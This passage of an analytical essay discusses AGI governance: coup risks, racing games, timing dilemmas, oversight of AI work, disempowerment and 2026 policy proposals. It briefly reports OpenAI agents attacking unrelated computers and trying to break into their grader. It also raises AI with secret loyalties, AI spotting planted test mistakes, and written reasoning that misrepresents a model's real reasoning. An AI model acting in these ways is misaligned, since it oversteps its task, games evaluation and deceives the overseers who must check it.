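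They suggest safeguards for each. Developers could train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors could check it for secret loyalties. Governments and companies could also give several groups access to the most powerful systems, so that no single group would have a decisive advantage.

The argument does not show how likely such a coup is. Nobody has carried one out, so the evidence comes from older coups and from what AI might be able to do. A group that controlled only software would still need people to occupy a capital and run its power stations, at least until robots could do it. Other companies and governments would probably have powerful AI of their own and might detect the plot. A few months' lead might help the group a lot or very little, as in a race between countries.

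Secret loyalties in AI systems seem the hardest danger to rule out, because a hidden instruction would leave no sign in ordinary use. The risk from open loyalty depends more on politics. A president could declare an emergency and then replace officials with obedient AI, which many people might see at the time as a sensible way to work faster.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. Giving more groups access to AI that can design weapons makes it harder for one group to dominate the others, but gives more people the chance to misuse the AI. An AI that refuses illegal orders must be able to distinguish them from legal ones. If a president declared an emergency and the legislature called the declaration unlawful, an AI in the army would have to obey one of them before a court had ruled. Its developers would probably have influenced that choice months earlier, when they wrote its instructions.

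## Why oversight and coordination would stay hard

A country might settle who has the right to decide about AGI and still struggle to govern the technology. Rivals could ignore its decisions, and it would often have to make them before anyone knew the system's effects. Its officials would rely on work they couldn't check, and its citizens might lose much of their power to influence the government. A recognised arrival would not remove these problems, because they do not come from doubt about whether AGI exists.

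### A race in plain sight

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each built AGI, and everyone knows it. Each can restrain itself, by testing every new system thoroughly before using it to build the next, or it can race. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they cut corners on safety and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table lists company A's payoff first.

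| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

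Reassurance would have been enough to stop the two governments in the earlier example from racing, because neither wanted to race alone. Here A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, so common knowledge that AGI has arrived doesn't change A's decision.

A reliably enforced penalty makes restraint the better choice for A, whatever B does. Suppose a regulator imposes a 2-unit fine on any company that races. If B restrains, A then gets 2 from racing and 3 from restraint. If B races, A gets 0 from racing and 1 from restraint.

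The fine needed to deter racing depends on how often the regulator catches racers. If the gain from racing is 1 unit and the regulator catches half of the racers, a fine of 2 units only cancels the gain. If it catches one in five, the fine would have to be more than 5 units.

The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains why violations of an AI agreement might be difficult to detect. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. There is no similar way to count how fast an AI is improving itself, and a data centre that is training a successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building could probably tell the difference, but a government would have to let a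 rival's inspectors into some of its most secret sites, which was already a sticking point for the Baruch Plan.

Rivals can also punish each other. Suppose the game repeats every month, and each company restrains until the other races, then races for ever. Cheating brings 4 once and 2 a month afterwards, while restraint brings 3 a month. If δ is the chance that there will be another month, restraint is at least as good when

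3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. Restraint could therefore last without a regulator if both companies thought the contest would probably continue. But a company that expects to win outright this month has no later rounds to worry about, so a strong belief in first-mover advantage would undermine this kind of restraint.

### If everyone would share the disaster

These payoffs leave out the possibility that a race ends in a catastrophe that hurts everyone, such as permanent loss of control over AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this possibility doesn't stop the race, because every player bears the same loss and it cancels out of their calculations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes more hopefully that a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest if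 the potential harm were great enough.

The small game above shows how either could be right. Suppose racing adds an expected loss that falls equally on both sides.

| Expected loss to each side | Best choice if the rival restrains | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | Race (4 against 3) | Race (2 against 1) |
| 2 if anyone races | Restrain (3 against 2) | Race (0 against −1) |
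| 2 if one side races, 4 if both do | Restrain (3 against 2) | Restrain (−1 against −2) |

In the middle row, a player whose rival is already racing will suffer the loss anyway, so it might as well race too. In the last row, a second racer adds so much danger that holding back is better even when the rival is racing. The better choice therefore depends largely on how much danger the second racer adds. If each racer has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, adding a second raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent. If the first racer is almost certain to lose control, a second adds little risk.

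Roussel and colleagues model two states that can pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They vary how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the technology is. States that are almost level are the most tempted to race. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

In the model, confidence that superintelligence is possible also encourages racing, because rivals who doubt that anyone can build it can't be sure that racing would gain them anything. A recognised arrival of AGI would probably increase that confidence. It might also increase the fear of losing control, which favours a pause, and it's unclear from the model which effect would be larger in practice.

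Both employees and heads of leading AI companies raised concerns about the pace of AI development in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They noted that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within two days.

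The governments were less keen on the slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", and that President Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". The New Indian Express points out that Trump's remark effectively sets the winner's advantage in Roussel's model to its maximum, where agreement is hardest. Both men could fully accept that AGI had arrived and still oppose the slowdown.

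### Too early, then too late

Even a government with no rivals would have trouble choosing when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's worst problem was the dust from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to cities, many lived in suburbs where they needed a car to get around.

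Governments have the best chance to act after a technology's effects become clear and before it becomes entrenched. Suppose schools adopt AI tutors, and it takes three years of exam results to show that pupils are learning to read less well. If the schools replace most of their teachers over eight years, officials have five years to respond. If the change takes three and a half years, officials have six months, less than most parliaments need to pass a law. If it takes two, most of the teachers are gone before the evidence arrives. Better AI can't do much to speed up that evidence, because collecting it means following children through three years of school.

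A sudden arrival would leave officials less time to respond only if people also adopted the technology quickly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, officials would have plenty of time in schools and hospitals. They would have much less in the AI companies, which can use a new system as soon as it works. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI's help.

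Collingridge recommended choices whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct easily, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For example, a school system could keep human teachers in a fifth of its schools to provide a comparison group and a supply of trained staff. That would cost money, and if the AI tutors turned out to be excellent, some children would have missed out.

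### Work that people cannot check unaided

Some work is hard to do but easy to check. A formal mathematical proof is the clearest case, because a simple program can test each step against fixed rules. Mathematicians don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, although they do have to make sure that it proves the right theorem. Most government work is harder to check. If an AI designs a pension reform, people might not notice the first serious mistake for thirty years.

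The volume of decisions also makes oversight hard. Suppose AI makes 20,000 decisions a day for a benefits agency, and 50 officials can each review 20 of them, or 5 per cent in total. If two decisions a day contain a serious mistake, the officials will come across one about every ten days. If they recognise only half the mistakes they see, they will catch one about every twenty days.

Another AI could review all 20,000, and the agency could test it by planting mistakes, much as testers carry fake weapons through airport security. If the AI finds 95 of 100 planted mistakes, it probably finds most real mistakes of the same kinds. But officials can plant only mistakes they have thought of, and the test fails if the AI can tell which ones are planted.

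An AI might also interfere with checks on it. The New Indian Express describes a METR investigation, dated 26 August 2026, of a group of OpenAI's software agents that attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Investigators discovered this attempt, but a more capable system might conceal one better.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, discuss two ways to check an AI's reasoning as well as its answers. Researchers can try to identify which parts of a neural network produce a given output, or they can have the model write out its reasoning for an auditor to read. Bullock and colleagues consider the first method promising but immature, especially for large models. The second is easier, but the written reasoning may not be what determined the model's answer.

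Finding a mistake is also useless if nobody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues mention a government fraud detection system that identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. An agency could set up such a procedure before AGI arrived, without any advance in computer science.

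Careful checking takes time, which rivals can use to get ahead. A bank whose staff approve every loan will be slower than one that lets AI approve them, and may lose its customers. If every bank reasons this way, they are playing the racing game again, and a penalty on all of them might help for the same reason.

### Bargaining power

People might lose control of their societies even if every AI did what its owners wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate its citizens and to avoid provoking them too much. That reason would be much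 weaker if AI did most of their work.

The closest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it can more easily ignore them. A general strike would soon empty the treasury of a government that gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxing wages, but one that gets 95 per cent from taxing AI companies could wait for the strikers to run out of money. That government might still hold elections, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and even what the existing laws meant.

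Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would correct another. Companies that profited from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A government could tax those companies and support the people who had lost their jobs, but those people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

Governments might still answer to citizens whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most rich democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, which suggests that strong institutions can keep a government accountable when the country gets rich without its citizens' labour. Neither case is conclusive. Norway still taxes its workers, and pensioners live in countries where human officials and soldiers obey the election result.

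*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A political backlash could interrupt it. American voters were already using local ballots to oppose data centres in November 2026, when most of them still had their jobs.

A sudden, recognised arrival could even help people resist disempowerment, which is hardest to resist when it is so slow that nobody notices until people have lost their leverage. In the first months after a clear arrival, everyone would know what was happening, and firms and governments would still need nearly all their workers, so a general strike would probably be more effective then than at any later time. But the strikers would have to agree on what to demand, and a programmer who wanted AI banned might struggle to agree with a patient who was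 waiting for it to find a cure.

### The narrow corridor

A weakened state could also leave citizens unsafe. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that it suppresses society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. Building on this idea, Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

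It could strengthen the state by making surveillance and enforcement very cheap. In 2022 Tesla recalled its driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this all the time, and the police mostly ignore it. If an AI watched every camera, the police could fine every driver every time. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook minor offences, and perfect enforcement would make them oppressive. (It might also persuade legislators to repeal some of them.)

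AGI could weaken the state by helping people hide money and invent identities, or by overwhelming officials with the activity of billions of AI agents. Measures to prevent this can give the state too much power. Requiring a licence to use powerful AI, for example, would keep it from some criminals but would also let the government decide which of its opponents could use it. Bullock and colleagues recommend combining privacy technology, human oversight and rules that adapt quickly.

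The corridor is a useful warning that a remedy can go too far, but it is hard to use as a guide. Nobody can measure its width, so people may find out that a remedy was excessive only after it has done damage. A country could also have both problems at once, with a government that reads every citizen's messages but cannot give orders to the company whose AI reads them.

### Five proposals from 2026

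Politicians and AI companies made many proposals in 2026. Five of them address different parts of these problems.

| Proposal | Racing | Timing | Checking AI's work | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A racer could lose the American market | Tests change every quarter at first | Independent experts test models | Little effect |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Binds developers in America only | Acts before entrenchment | Avoids the AI that is hardest to check | Workers keep it for longer |
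| Manchester Compact | Could include China and the United States | Talks in 2027 | Covers human oversight and independent checks | Little effect |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | No effect | Could start before jobs disappear | No effect | Provides income but not necessarily power |
| Anthropic's delay | One company restrains alone | Gains a few days | Gives its staff more time | No effect |

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed his standards body in July. According to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. AI companies would provide most of the money, and independent technical experts would sit on the board. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable,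 models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Of the five, this is the most practical way to check AI's abilities. Exclusion from the American market would be a serious penalty for many companies, but it might not deter a Chinese laboratory that sold little there. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* finds it unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and notes that China wanted a global organisation open to all countries. Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Congress had not passed any meaningful federal law to regulate AI. Like the existing American review, the body's tests would miss a system that a company used only internally. Because the industry would fund the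 body, it might also come to serve the industry.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much stricter. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason. It could stop American companies from racing each other if the new department caught violators. But if China carried on, the United States would lose out by holding back alone, at least in the view of people who think superintelligence would benefit whoever built it. The Act also takes the early side of Collingridge's dilemma, because it would restrict AI while change was still fairly easy, based on traits that might turn out to be harmless.

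Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the Manchester Compact in November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is a considerable advantage. Principles without penalties would not change the payoffs in the racing game, but disclosure might. In Roussel's model, a state that is behind stops racing once it fears a catastrophe enough, and detailed reports of another country's near-disasters could raise that fear more than speeches would. If AGI arrived before the talks finished, governments would have only a draft agreement.

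OpenAI's public wealth fund would give citizens a share in the gains from AI, the value of which would depend on how much the fund owned. Suppose AI profits reach 20 per cent of GDP and the fund owns a tenth of the companies. It would earn 2 per cent of GDP, or about $1,800 a year for each person in a country with a GDP of $90,000 per head. That would be welcome but would replace only a thirtieth of what American workers now earn.

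A fund could also create the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. A government would find it harder to take away shares that people owned than to cut a payment, though people who needed money might sell their shares.

Anthropic's delay is the only one of the five that had already begun. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He called this substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about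 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay, but thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continued its other research in the meantime.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates suggest that these waiting periods would achieve more than the delay in training.

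| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the second row rests on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs.

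Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic delayed training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also did not seem to suffer for holding back alone. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but index funds had to buy them at the close, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. A pause long enough to matter would be a harder test of whether a company can hold back alone without suffering for it.

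### What cannot wait for AI's help

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even if AI wiser than humans will arrive soon, people could put off only some of their hardest decisions until then. They expect AI that can speed up research to bring perhaps a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make many important decisions in quick succession, for instance about new weapons of mass destruction or digital beings that might deserve moral consideration, and many of these decisions would be hard to reverse.

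In its summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought says that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but that others will come first. It adds that some solutions, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, are possible only before superintelligence arrives.

Agreements to share power have to come early because people will accept them only while they might lose. Suppose two countries each have a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner gets 100 units of wealth. Each values wealth at its square root, since the first hospital matters more than the tenth. Competing is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each country, and an equal split is worth √50 ≈ 7.1, so both should agree to split the wealth. Once one country has won, its 100 units are worth √100 = 10 to it, and sharing them equally would reduce that to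 7.1.

A country that was already 90 per cent sure of winning would refuse an equal split, because its chance of winning is worth 9 to it. It should still accept a split of 85 to 15, which is worth about 9.2 to it. Its rival should accept too, because the split is worth about 3.9 to the rival, whose chance of winning is worth only 1. An agreement could therefore be possible until quite late, on worse terms for the country that is behind. But the winner must also be unable to break the agreement, and countries would have to arrange that before there was a winner.

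An AI could draft an excellent law in a minute, but a parliament that takes two years to pass a law would still take two years unless it had already changed its procedures. Limits on emergency powers also have to be in place before an emergency begins.

Other decisions can wait, particularly those that are easy to reverse and depend on facts nobody has yet. A government does not need to choose the tax rate on AI profits or the content of retraining courses before AGI arrives. It does need the legal power to collect the tax and some way to find out what the companies earn. Rules made this early will contain mistakes, as Collingridge would have expected, so the government should also set a date to revise them.

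Leaving a decision until AI can help also leaves it to whoever controls the AI by then. The delay may lead to a better decision if that is a parliament backed by working courts and its own experts, but the executives of one company may never ask the AI whether they should share their power.
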